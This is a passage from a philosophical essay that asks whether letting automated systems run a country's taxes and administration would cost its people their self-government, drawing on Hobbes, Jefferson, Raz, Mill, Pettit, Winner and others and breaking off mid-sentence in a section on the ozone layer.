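Most modern citizens do not assemble to govern, and few want to. In the *Preface* to *The Sleeping Sovereign*, Richard Tuck (2016) credits Hobbes with one of the first full accounts of how a democracy could work without its citizens governing day to day. Citizens of the ancient democracies met constantly to settle all kinds of business, even court cases. Hobbes saw that a democratic people could instead decide who should rule and roughly how, and then withdraw, as a king might appoint a vizier before going to bed. Hobbes did little with the idea, but Tuck thinks it mattered far more to Rousseau, who writes in *The Social Contract* that government is a commission the sovereign people can limit, change or take back as it wishes.

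The constitutional scholar Neil Walker (2018), in the lecture *When sovereigns stir*, describes the modern form of this arrangement, in which the people set the constitutional rules and leave daily business to governments. They act directly in a revolution or, more often, to amend the constitution under strict conditions.

If this is a good account of democracy, it is a problem for the argument about machines. A country could ignore its treasury for decades and still be sovereign, just as a king is still king while he sleeps. The dozing taxi passenger isn't choosing the route, but she is still the customer and can redirect the driver when she wakes. Premise 3, that people will intervene less and less, would then describe a normal democracy, and the argument would depend entirely on premise 4.

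Sandra Field (2020), in *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, argues that sovereignty and government, which Tuck separates, cannot stay apart for long. She points out that the sleeping sovereign is prominent only in Hobbes's earlier writings and is missing from *Leviathan*. Tuck would attribute the omission to political prudence. Field argues that Hobbes had a better reason, having come to see power as something people have through their everyday dealings with one another. A sovereign who takes no part in those dealings will probably lose the power to command, and on waking will either be ineffective or start a conflict.

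In the imagined country, voters who had ignored the budget for thirty years might reject it in a referendum and then find that no one could write another, so the old one would continue under a new name. Or half the ministries might obey the voters while the other half kept following the system, and each side would have a reasonable legal argument.

Britain's departure from the European Union gives some support to each side. Britain had left its trade negotiations to European officials since 1973. In 2016 its voters decided to take back this power, among others, and they succeeded, as Tuck would expect of a sovereign that wakes. But the country did not leave the EU's trade rules until the end of 2020, after years of bitter dispute over what the vote required, and the government had to recruit trade negotiators because it had employed so few. Field's warning about conflict fits those years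 well. Still, the voters were not powerless, because Britain had kept its own parliament, courts, tax office and civil service in daily use, and the old trade rules stayed in force while it prepared.

Field's argument is the stronger one for automated government. A people can delegate many decisions if it still makes enough of them itself to remain capable of making the rest. But her claim is about what is likely, and she doesn't say how long a people can delegate before it becomes powerless. Nor does her claim require citizens to attend to everything. Most people will always be left out of most decisions because things have to get done, and a country that reopened every question each week could not complete long projects such as building a hospital.

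### People who never agreed

So far this section has treated "the people" as one person who chooses, sleeps and wakes, but in a real vote some people lose. Suppose 6 million citizens of the imagined country had voted to hand over its direction permanently and 4 million had voted against. Hobbes would say that the 4 million tacitly agreed to accept the assembly's decision when they joined it, and must now treat the sovereign's acts as their own. If they had stayed away, they would still have to submit or remain in a state of war with everyone else.

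Rousseau asks what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He says majority rule is itself a convention that everyone must have accepted at least once. A more practical reason why losers usually accept a result is that they may win next time. A permanent handover takes that chance away, so the majority would be using majority rule to remove what made it acceptable to the minority. Ordinary votes can also have permanent effects. If a parliament floods a valley for a reservoir, the villagers cannot get their houses back, but they can still vote on later decisions.

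Children have an even stronger complaint than the 4 million, who at least had a vote. Rousseau held that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free. Thomas Paine made this a political principle in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had argued that the English Parliament of 1688 bound later generations to the monarchy, and Paine replied that each generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it.

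Thomas Jefferson, in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, had tried to calculate how long a generation's decisions could last. He began from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not run up charges on it for those who come after. Since people are born and die every day, he needed a date on which one generation gives way to the next, and he chose the point at which most of the adults who made a decision have died. A French mortality table implied that half of all people aged 21 or over would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after that time. Anyone who enforces it longer does so by force and not by right. (People now live much longer, and in a rich country the same method would give a term of more than thirty years.)

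Jefferson foresaw the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike, so they are as free as if it had expired. He replied in the letter that repeal would be as good as expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which is not true under any form of government. The people "cannot assemble themselves", their representatives do not represent them equally, and factions and bribes get in the way. A law that expires is therefore much easier to manage than one that must be repealed. In the terms used here, repeal is a veto rule and expiry is an approval rule. Jefferson had noticed that the choice between them matters even when everyone has the same formal rights.

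*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's objection that the living have a title only to the earth in its natural state. He argues that if they also benefit from improvements the dead made, they take on an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. A defender of the imagined country could say that its young people inherited short waiting lists and low crime from those who built the systems, and that it might be ungrateful to keep these benefits and reject the terms. But such an obligation is a reason to give something in return, and perhaps to think hard before changing anything, and it would be strange if the young could meet it only by never making another decision.

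In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that what the living owe to people not yet born cannot rest on a bargain, because those people cannot press a claim or offer anything in return. He thought that the living must preserve a humanity capable of taking responsibility for itself. Good hospitals alone would not satisfy that duty. Neither would an expiry date in a law that delegates the treasury to machines, because if the law lapses when nobody alive has ever drawn up a budget, parliament will renew it.

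## What is lost if the machines govern well

Parliament might also renew the law for the better reason that the system does the job better than people ever did. Suppose this is true of all the country's systems, that they are competent and benevolent and will stay that way, and that people live longer and happier lives because of them. According to premise 5, the people have still lost their self-determination, so anyone who accepts the premise has to explain what is missing from such a country.

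Taxes are a good test case because they are technical enough to delegate and important enough to have started revolutions. Suppose a single system sets every tax in the imagined country. Over twenty years it has raised enough to pay for public services in full, left the poorest families better off than parliament ever did, and cut the time people spend on a tax return to ten minutes. Only voters can overrule the system. If 200,000 citizens sign a petition against a new tax schedule, the country holds a referendum, and if voters reject the schedule, last year's rates stay in force. A small tax office keeps enough trained staff to carry out the result. Voters have rejected one schedule so far, because it taxed inherited houses.

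Then the country abolishes the referendum. The software stays the same, and so does everybody's tax bill.

### When good results stop favouring democracy

Many people defend democracy by its results. Voters know where a policy hurts, and politicians who can lose their jobs have a reason to listen and to stay honest. This is the instrumental case for self-government, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on the chance of error. Let *p* be the chance in any year that the system makes a serious mistake and voters correct it, and let *L* be the loss they prevent. Let *q* be the chance that voters reject a good schedule, and *G* what that costs. On average, the referendum is worth

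*pL* − *qG*

a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that voters prevent a loss of 30 billion crowns, and a 5% chance that they reject a good schedule at a cost of 2 billion. The referendum then gains the country 300 million crowns a year and costs it 100 million, so it is well worth keeping. But if the system never makes a serious mistake, *p* is zero and only the cost remains. The instrumental case then favours abolishing the referendum.

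In practice nobody could know that *p* is zero. With these figures, the country should keep the referendum unless *p* is below about one in 300, and twenty good years would not establish that. A system with a 5% chance of disaster each year would still have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through twenty years without one. This is probably the best reply to anyone who actually proposes such a system. However, the reply depends on doubting that the system governs well, and under premise 5 people lose something even if it does.

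Defenders of premise 5 must therefore argue instead that self-government has value in itself. Suppose two countries have identical taxes, but citizens debated and voted on them in one, while a system set them in the other. Anyone who thinks the voters have something valuable that the others lack, apart from protection against future mistakes, accepts the claim. A sceptic can reply that this reaction is hard to trust. Nobody has lived under a ruler who was certain to stay good, so people who try to imagine one may still be worrying that the ruler will change.

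### The case for obeying a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best argument for letting the system set the taxes. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that an authority can be legitimate if it serves the people it commands. Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) sets out three conditions for this.

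1. People act better on the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority than if they don't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This is the independence condition.
3. The authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it commands. This is the dependence thesis.

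A taxpayer in the imagined country already has a reason to pay her fair share towards the hospitals. She can't work out what that share is, because it depends on what ten million other people earn and need. If the system can, she will come closer to paying her fair share by paying the amount it sets than by sending whatever seems right to her. Raz adds that an authority's command replaces her own weighing of the reasons, so she shouldn't treat it as one more reason to weigh. He denies that this means giving up her judgement, because she uses it in deciding to follow the authority, much as she might in deciding to take advice.

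Consent plays only a small part in this theory. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks it can at most legitimise an authority that would otherwise fall just short. A tax system that easily met the three conditions would remain legitimate even if the country abolished the referendum.

The independence condition limits this argument. Raz values autonomy, by which he means people partly creating their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. Even if a system chose better husbands than women choose for themselves, it would not have the authority to arrange marriages. The duty on diesel is clearly unlike marriage. A tax on inherited houses is a harder case, because it involves what people owe their children and what they owe strangers. Even so, one voter among ten million does not decide such a tax for herself in the way she decides whom to marry. Extending Raz's limit to taxes requires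 a further premise, that a people also has a life of its own to shape. Someone who thinks only individuals have such lives will reject that premise.

Raz also wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", since people cannot reliably follow the right authority if they can't tell which one it is. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement, and that Raz has to choose. Keeping it makes following an authority compatible with relying on one's own judgement, as Raz says it is, while dropping it allows a government to promote the good life among citizens who have false beliefs about it, as Raz also says it may. Keeping the requirement suits a theory of free people better. A tax system with twenty years of independently audited results might then have authority, while an equally good system that nobody could check would have none.

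### Why being right does not make anyone the boss

Even if the Norwegian tax office understood the imagined country's economy better than anyone who lived there, it couldn't start sending tax demands to that country's citizens. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of whether a political authority is legitimate, and the Norwegian example suggests why. Other critics, whom Raz answers in his article, say that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule.

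In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third, because knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but she is not entitled to operate if the patient refuses.

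Estlund's argument assumes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view (roughly, every view that is not unreasonable). People can reasonably disagree about who is wise. They may also suspect that any group of experts has unnoticed biases that could do more harm than its knowledge does good.

A machine's public record might weaken this premise. If the system has predicted revenue more accurately than every economist for twenty years, its skill at doing so is hard to reasonably deny. But setting taxes well also requires knowing what they are for, and *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that no established science tells a society which goal to optimise. Suppose one tax schedule leaves the average household with 52,000 crowns and the poorest tenth with 14,000, while another leaves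 them with 50,000 and 17,000. A perfect forecast could provide all four numbers without showing which schedule is better. Estlund's argument is therefore much more convincing about a society's goals than about the means of reaching them.

A lot also depends on who counts as qualified. If almost everyone does, parliament has no authority either, because anarchists reject it. If nobody who doubts a well-tested system counts, the objection to the system disappears. Estlund also considers competence relevant. He thinks democracy owes part of its authority to making better decisions than a random procedure would, so a parliament that set taxes disastrously could not defend itself just by pointing to its elections.

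### The good despot and the mild one

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He first pointed out that such a despot would have to follow every branch of the administration in every district, with only twenty-four hours in a day, or find the few people who could do it for him. An automated treasury would come much closer to doing this than any king. But Mill said his argument did not depend on this difficulty, and he assumed for the sake of argument that the despot would provide good laws, fair courts and light taxes.

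Mill argued that people under a good despot would stop thinking about public affairs, because few people take the trouble to think about matters they cannot influence. They would also stop caring, because someone who has nothing to do for her country will not love it. Eventually the whole nation would decline. Mill considered a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in any fairly civilised country, because it does more to weaken people's minds and energies. He blamed the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

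The claim that people only think hard about what they can affect is too strong. Millions of people study football closely without affecting the results, and Mill himself allowed that scientists and a few studious people would keep thinking. His claim about decline is weaker still, because it rests on a sweeping contrast between Europe and the "Oriental" world that owes more to the prejudices of his time than to evidence. Rome also lasted for centuries after Tiberius, and if the systems are certain to stay good, a bad ruler like Tiberius will never follow them.

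The remaining loss, the damage to people's minds and sympathies, is serious, but it is still a bad result. If people's lives are better in every respect, their minds cannot have withered, and the systems must have left them something worth deciding. Mill's argument therefore shows that giving people better lives is much harder than shortening waiting lists, but it doesn't establish that self-government has value apart from its results.

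Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press, elected councils and open discussion. Public opinion will sometimes turn against him. If he gives way, he is no longer a despot but a kind of constitutional king. If he doesn't, he has to suppress his critics or live in permanent conflict with them. The same choice arises in the tax system whenever people dislike a schedule. The referendum lets them overturn it. Without the referendum, suppression or lasting conflict can be avoided only if citizens never object for long, and Mill thought that good schools would not produce such citizens. Any real education, he wrote, makes people "claim to have the control of their own actions", and he gave the example of the Jesuits, who had educated the leaders of the French Enlightenment. If the systems taught children well, some would grow up to demand the referendum back. If nobody did, that might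 be because the systems had shaped what people wanted.

Mill made one exception, for a temporary dictator who uses all his power to remove whatever prevents a nation from being free. A system that took over tax collection for five years to clean up a corrupt revenue service, and then handed back control, could meet this standard.

Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1840), feared something similar but did not think elections would prevent it. He imagined a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" and spared people the trouble of thinking. It would resemble a parent, except that parents prepare their children to grow up. He argued that people want both to be led and to be free, so they elect their guardians, coming out of their dependence just long enough to choose a master.

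Tocqueville thought that people learn to judge public affairs by making small decisions often, and that a rare vote on a large question cannot keep them in practice, so they will eventually use even that vote badly. In the imagined country, the citizens of a market town can use the referendum to strike down the entire tax schedule, but they may not set the fee for a fish stall. Tocqueville found such a combination absurd and predicted that it would not last.

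Tocqueville seems to have been wrong about that. Many European countries have combined a strong central administration with free elections for generations. Swiss voters periodically have to renew their federal government's right to levy income tax and VAT, and in 2018 about 84% voted in favor. But the Swiss also vote often on local matters and set many of their taxes locally, which is close to what Tocqueville recommended. He wanted local bodies and associations to share in the work of government, and a free press and strong courts to protect individuals. He would probably have told the imagined country to let its towns set some taxes, even if they did it worse than the system. He also thought an elected guardian was far better than one who answered to nobody.

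### The kind master

Mill also complained that a good despot's subjects, however much liberty they enjoyed, would know that he could take it back. This complaint does not depend on what happens to people's minds. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom on it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that the Romans regarded a slave as unfree no matter how much latitude his master gave him, because even a slave who spent his days as he liked could do so only with his master's permission.

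*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A law that citizens can effectively contest may therefore restrict them without dominating them. A kind master still dominates, because kindness affects how he uses his power, not whether he has it. Pettit's argument therefore still holds if the machines govern well.

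Pettit's own example concerns taxes. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, he says that the American colonists had reason enough to revolt because the British crown could tax them without their consent, even though it did not always do so. (The events of 1766 fit this well. Parliament repealed the hated stamp tax and, on the same day, declared that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever".)

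Pettit's account depends on what counts as a "capacity" to interfere. A large enough group of neighbours could always rob a man if they agreed to, so if the mere possibility of interference dominates him, nobody has ever been free. But if only likely interference counts, a master who is certain to stay kind does not dominate anyone. Pettit needs something in between, such as laws and courts that would make the robbery difficult even if the neighbours wanted to commit it. This answer is sensible, and a referendum is a similar constraint, but it doesn't settle how much constraint is enough.

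Sparrow applies the theory to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets, and Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He also considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. He grants that this would be an improvement. But a free people's government must also be "hostage to reason", meaning that it loses power if it fails to convince them, and people could not remove a superintelligence.

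In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that the same reasoning applies to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many admirers of Pettit would be reluctant to say. Luck also quotes Pettit's remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he describes.

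A republican could accept the conclusion about God, or she could answer that people can choose whether to build a ruler but have no such choice about God. That answer explains why the argument matters more for machines, but it does not show that a perfectly good ruler takes anything from the people he rules. The two sides seem to differ about a basic value, since some people want to be independent even of someone who would never harm them and others see no point in it.

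### Whether a machine can be a master

Sparrow's superintelligence has wishes that might change, but the tax system may have none. Pettit defines arbitrary power by reference to a will, and something without a will cannot act as it pleases. A mountain range restricts where people can go without dominating them. Pettit's "tough-luck test" asks whether people can blame an unwelcome decision on bad luck rather than someone's ill will towards them. A tax bill from a machine without a will passes this test easily. The machine may even reduce domination, because it replaces inspectors who could make life difficult for taxpayers they disliked.

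The tax system may be less passive than a mountain. Chan and colleagues measure an algorithm's agency by how much it works out for itself how to reach a goal, how directly it affects the world without human intervention, how far it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. None of these requires consciousness. The tax system has a great deal of all four, and it could easily choose taxes that its builders never foresaw. But this kind of agency does not give it wishes of its own for people to be subject to. Chan and colleagues also insist that humans remain responsible, just as an employer can be liable for hiring someone carelessly.

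It therefore makes sense to ask who can change the system. Suppose the referendum is gone and the company that maintains the software can change any tax rate with an update. The company then dominates every taxpayer, even if it never changes a rate, and the machine is only its instrument. Three ministers who shared the password to the system would dominate taxpayers in the same way. Most present-day examples are of this type, since a company or agency could usually change the system if it wished. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising threaten republican liberty because people have little power over the systems that influence them. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends the argument to AI systems that seem more benign, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on them.

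Suppose instead that the founders destroyed the password, and nobody alive can alter the system. No person then has discretion over anyone's taxes. Calling this arrangement dominating stretches an idea that began with a master who could choose to act differently, though one could defend the term by citing the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which notes that people who suffer domination typically have cause to resent either a dominator or the institutions that make domination possible. The term seems even less natural in light of Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit's 2026 paper answers. Kolodny thinks people object to having a master because it makes them the inferior of another person, and the system is not a person.

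A simpler description is that nobody dominates these citizens, but they still do not govern themselves. Their taxes would be the same whatever they came to think about taxation. This is enough for premise 5, which requires only that the country's direction no longer depends on its people's judgement. Pettit's argument explains well what is wrong when somebody holds the password, but when nobody does, defenders of premise 5 have to rely on the value of self-government itself.

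### Reasons that people can follow

Even with the referendum, voters need some idea of what they are voting on. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand the reasoning behind them. Algorithms that people cannot follow make both harder. Danaher concludes that government by such algorithms, or "algocracy", threatens legitimacy even if its decisions are good. He doubts that people could easily resist it, because the systems are so useful, or that they could speed up their own minds enough to keep pace.

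*Freedom in the Society of Control* (Laniuk, 2020) illustrates the danger with a novel by Bolesław Prus. A pharaoh's army is about to defeat rebellious priests when the chief priest raises his hands and the sun goes dark. The soldiers flee, not knowing that the priests had predicted an eclipse and arranged for the attack to happen that day. The priests' knowledge gave them power only because they kept it secret, so some basic astronomy would have saved the pharaoh. An opaque tax system could be harder to deal with, because perhaps nobody understands it well enough to explain it.

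Danaher's demand for understanding is somewhat too strict, since few people understand the tax codes they live under now. They rely on accountants, journalists and opposition parties to interpret the codes for them. A fairer requirement is that independent people can follow the reasoning and everyone else can question those people. A system that published its reasons in a form rival economists could check would meet this requirement, so Danaher's argument is mainly an objection to opacity. The argument will also fail to persuade anyone who thinks only results matter, because they do not accept that legitimacy requires understanding.

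Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who hold power need more than a good purpose. They must also use the power in the right way and have the right to hold it, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they meet these requirements. The powerful therefore owe the whole community an explanation of their decisions, including any computer systems they use to make them. A letter telling a widow that her tax rose because her house is worth more would not be enough. The public would also need to know why the system taxes houses, who chose its objective and who can change it.

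One objection is that testing can replace explanation. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without fully understanding how they worked, because patients fell asleep and woke up again. But tests like this show only that something works, not that whoever is in charge has any right to be, which is half of what Lazar wants people to be able to check. A more troubling problem is that an explanation achieves little if nobody can act on it, as when a despot publishes excellent reasons for his decisions. If the founders destroyed the password, there may be no powerful person left who owes anyone an explanation, which is a good argument against building the system that way.

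### The tax system with and without the referendum

Abolishing the referendum changes nobody's taxes, so the various tests disagree about whether it matters.

| Test | With the referendum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the results good? | Yes, apart from voters' mistakes | Yes |
| Do people act better on their own reasons by obeying? | Yes | Yes |
| Do people stay in practice at judging public affairs? | A little | Hardly at all |
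| Does the system's authority rest on more than expertise? | Yes | No |
| Are people free from anyone's discretion over their taxes? | Mostly | Only if nobody can change the system |
| Can people follow the system's reasons? | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

Raz's theory could support a compromise. The system might set the duty on diesel without appeal, while voters kept the final say on taxes that express what people owe one another. When they rejected the tax on inherited houses, they may have given up money that would have paid for nurses. If people should settle that question for themselves, the referendum served its purpose even if they settled it badly. The line between the two kinds of tax would be blurred, and someone would have to decide where to draw it, which is a good reason to let voters decide that too.

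The referendum protects majorities better than minorities. If six million people like a schedule that ruins the other four million, the vote only transfers discretion from the system to the six million. Pettit wants individuals and groups to be able to challenge a decision in public themselves, so he would probably ask for courts and an appeals process too. This case is less of a problem for Estlund's argument, because the four million had an equal vote.

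The nineteen schedules that nobody challenged are compatible with self-government if people were paying attention. But if voters could not follow the schedules, the referendum would make taxes depend on their moods rather than their judgement, and premise 1 requires judgement. Either a vote or an explanation alone is therefore worth much less than it appears.

If the system never errs, the referendum costs the country 100 million crowns a year, or ten crowns per citizen. Most people would surely pay that to have the final say on their taxes, and it would be odd to call them irrational for valuing self-government that much. If the referendum instead led to 5,000 deaths a year, a decent people might well give it up. They would still lose something, because good results would not return the decision to them. But it would be hard to tell the 5,000 people who would otherwise die each year that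 no result could make up for that loss.

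## The objection that nobody controlled civilisation before

Anyone who says that a people has lost its self-determination assumes that it once had some. But nobody voted for farming, money, cities or the English language, or for the states, slavery and diseases of crowded towns that emerged over thousands of years. If a people governs itself only when its direction depends on its own judgement, as premise 1 says, then perhaps no people ever has, and there is no self-determination for automated systems to take away.

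Very different kinds of writers have supplied material for this objection. They disagree about whether the lack of control is good or disastrous, and about what exactly nobody controls.

### Institutions that nobody designed

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". For example, villagers who take the same short cut across a field make a footpath without meaning to.

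The economist Friedrich Hayek built a defence of markets on this idea, which he called spontaneous order. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. No planner could gather everything these manufacturers know about their own workshops, so Hayek expected that trying to direct the whole economy would make it worse.

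The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended government in a similar way. As the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) explains in *Autonomous Technology*, Lindblom thought that no official could grasp a whole society and that none needed to. Officials change policy in small steps, and if one agency neglects an interest, another looks out for it. Winner asks why all these adjustments should add up to anything good. Looking at modern cities, he suspects that a process like the invisible hand can also produce bad results.

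If Hayek is right, a country that lets machines do its buying, selling and planning may only be replacing one undirected order with another. But people can control an order that they didn't design. In September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Nobody planned all the journeys before or after the switch, but parliament had deliberately changed the rule that every driver followed. Hayek accepted changes of this kind. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he wrote that law that grows case by case can reach a dead end, and that legislators may then have to correct it.

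### Whether anyone steers technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought people had lost control altogether. *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", meaning all the methods, in every field of life, that people have rationally worked out for efficiency. Ellul argues that people only seem to choose between methods, because they always take the most efficient one, and a machine could make the same selection. In a passage that Winner quotes, he calls the human being "a device for recording effects and results".

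This argument works only if "most efficient" has a single meaning. A city choosing between a tram line and a motorway must first decide how much weight to give travel time, money, noise and deaths. Ellul answers that people no longer ask such questions, and that "happiness" and "justice" have become empty words used to justify whatever technique requires. He may be right that people have this habit, but they can break it.

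Winner takes the phrase "autonomous technology" from Ellul but doubts that technology is literally autonomous. He calls the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asks what experiences have led so many intelligent people to believe it. He compares the phrase to the word "soul" as a sceptic understands it, a name for something people can't yet explain. He says somebody is still at the wheel of the car, but he thinks ordinary talk about tools and their users hides several ways in which drivers lose control.

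One form of uncontrolled change is drift. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland began to herd reindeer with snowmobiles, which they bought to round up animals faster. Because they no longer needed to stay with the herds all winter, the tame reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the mechanised round-ups put a strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their animals and gave up herding, and a very equal society quickly became an unequal one. Nobody had chosen this outcome, although each family had decided for itself whether to buy a snowmobile. Winner says of such changes that "we do not remember having been consulted". He adds that people who might have objected often organise only after the harm is done.

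People also change their goals to suit the means they have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. American educators feared that pupils were losing the ability to write because machine-scored college entrance tests did not measure it. Schools had adopted the tests to find educated pupils, but then began to want pupils who did well on the tests.

Finally, complex systems can leave even the person in charge unable to act. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered his army to mobilise under a plan to attack in the west. One of its forty corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and told his chief of staff, Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that it could not be done. The historian Barbara Tuchman, whose account Winner follows, cited evidence that the plan could have been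 halted. But the Kaiser was in no position to check, and a ruler who can't check such a claim has already lost much of his power to reverse a decision.

Winner thinks electronics makes this worse, because computers take over connections that a person once had to attend to at each step. The result, he says, is "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". He suggests that groups disconnect selected systems for a while, with care for people's safety, to learn how much they depend on those systems. This suggestion would make no sense if technology were beyond control, so Winner supports the objection less than his title implies. He thinks people had lost a great deal of control by 1977, but he sees this as a failing that they could correct or make worse. His account of complexity also supports premise 3, that people will intervene less and less.

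### States and companies as earlier machines

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman argues that people have been building artificial agents with superhuman powers, namely states and corporations, since the seventeenth century. He thinks nobody can explain what these agents do by adding up what their members think and do. People can also reproduce them almost anywhere, as they would a machine, and countries as different as Denmark and South Korea have grown prosperous as modern states. Runciman credits these agents with helping to bring about longer lives, economic growth and mass education, and calls the change the "First Singularity". If he is right, people handed over control centuries ago and have mostly lived better for it, although he also blames states and corporations for global wars, colonial exploitation and damage to the environment.

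In a hostile review, *David Runciman's armchair politics* (2023), Oliver Eagleton complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it for anything collective. If every organised group is an inhuman agent, then villagers who vote to mend their well have handed control to a machine, and collective self-determination is impossible by definition. The argument about automated government therefore depends on distinguishing groups that decide through their members' judgement from systems that decide without it.

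Runciman makes part of that distinction himself. He grants that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human origins and make-up, and warns that thinking machines may change this. A ministry can frustrate everyone who works in it, but its clerks can still warn a minister, leak a document or resign. His history is therefore a reason to worry, as he does, about the next handover, to thinking machines.

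### Values that drift

The economist Robin Hanson's version is about what people want. He says in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". When the world had many separate cultures, those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy more successful neighbours, so customs could improve without anyone directing them. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he says that there are now fewer large cultures, the world's elites increasingly share one, values change faster than ever, and little weeds out the bad changes. Hanson calls this cultural drift and regards falling birth rates as a symptom.

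South Korea gives him some support. Its governments spent heavily for well over a decade to encourage births, but by 2023 the fertility rate had fallen to 0.72 children per woman. A parliament can control its whole budget and still be unable to change what people want from life. This version of the objection is harder to answer than Hayek's because setting a society's direction means choosing its ends, and even a parliament that nobody could override might be pursuing ends that people had absorbed without choosing them.

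*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since Hanson wants to speak for humanity and not just for a culture that may die out. A couple who think carefully and decide to have one child have used their own judgement, even if the national number of births alarms economists. People can also change a culture on purpose. The share of American adults who smoke fell from more than 40% in the mid-1960s to about 12% in the early 2020s, after doctors publicised the dangers and governments taxed cigarettes and restricted where people could smoke. Governments evidently can have some influence over what people want, though they have much less control over it than over taxes.

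### Civilisation and a people

The objection is most convincing when applied to civilisation as a whole. Humanity has no parliament, and as Blake Smith writes in *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, it "is not a coherent political actor". But premise 1 is about a people, and a people can govern itself without governing the world. Although Icelanders did not control the financial crisis of 2008, they rejected deals for repaying Britain and the Netherlands after an Icelandic bank failed, in referendums in 2010 and 2011. Similarly, the route still depends on the judgement of the taxi passenger who is watching the road, even though she didn't lay out the city's streets.

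Premise 1 requires only that people's judgement makes a difference to where they go from the circumstances they are in; requiring a people to design those circumstances would be absurd. The objection must therefore show that people's judgement made no difference in the past, which is much harder than showing that nobody had a plan.

### Human hands at every step

Institutions that nobody designed still depended on human labour and judgement. In Hayek's example, the price of tin moves because a buyer in one workshop decides she can manage with less. AI systems trading with one another would also produce prices that nobody had set, so the order would be just as spontaneous. But it would reflect people's knowledge and wishes only where the systems had learned them from people. A purchasing manager who refuses to deal with a dangerous mine slightly influences the market, and that influence ends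 when a system takes over her job, unless somebody has instructed it to consider miners' welfare. Her employer's need for her work also contributes to implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve the people they depend on.

This reply is easy to overstate. Moltke's railways had people at every step, but their presence did not help the Kaiser turn the army round. People in large organisations often do as they are told, and Winner describes how those nearest to a crime say they followed orders while those furthest away say they didn't know.

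Still, human participation gives people chances to refuse, and they occasionally do. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to fire on crowds mutinied instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Such refusals are rare, but rulers always have to allow for the possibility. The commander of an automated army would not have to, so people would lose this check on power even if they had never controlled their army in any other way.

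### The ozone layer

People have also changed course on purpose. The best example is their response to chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, whose use had spread without anyone directing it. Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs around 1928 as a safe coolant for refrigerators. Companies later put them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and unintentionally damaged the atmosphere.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science, but the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them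 as possible errors and scientists were still checking them.

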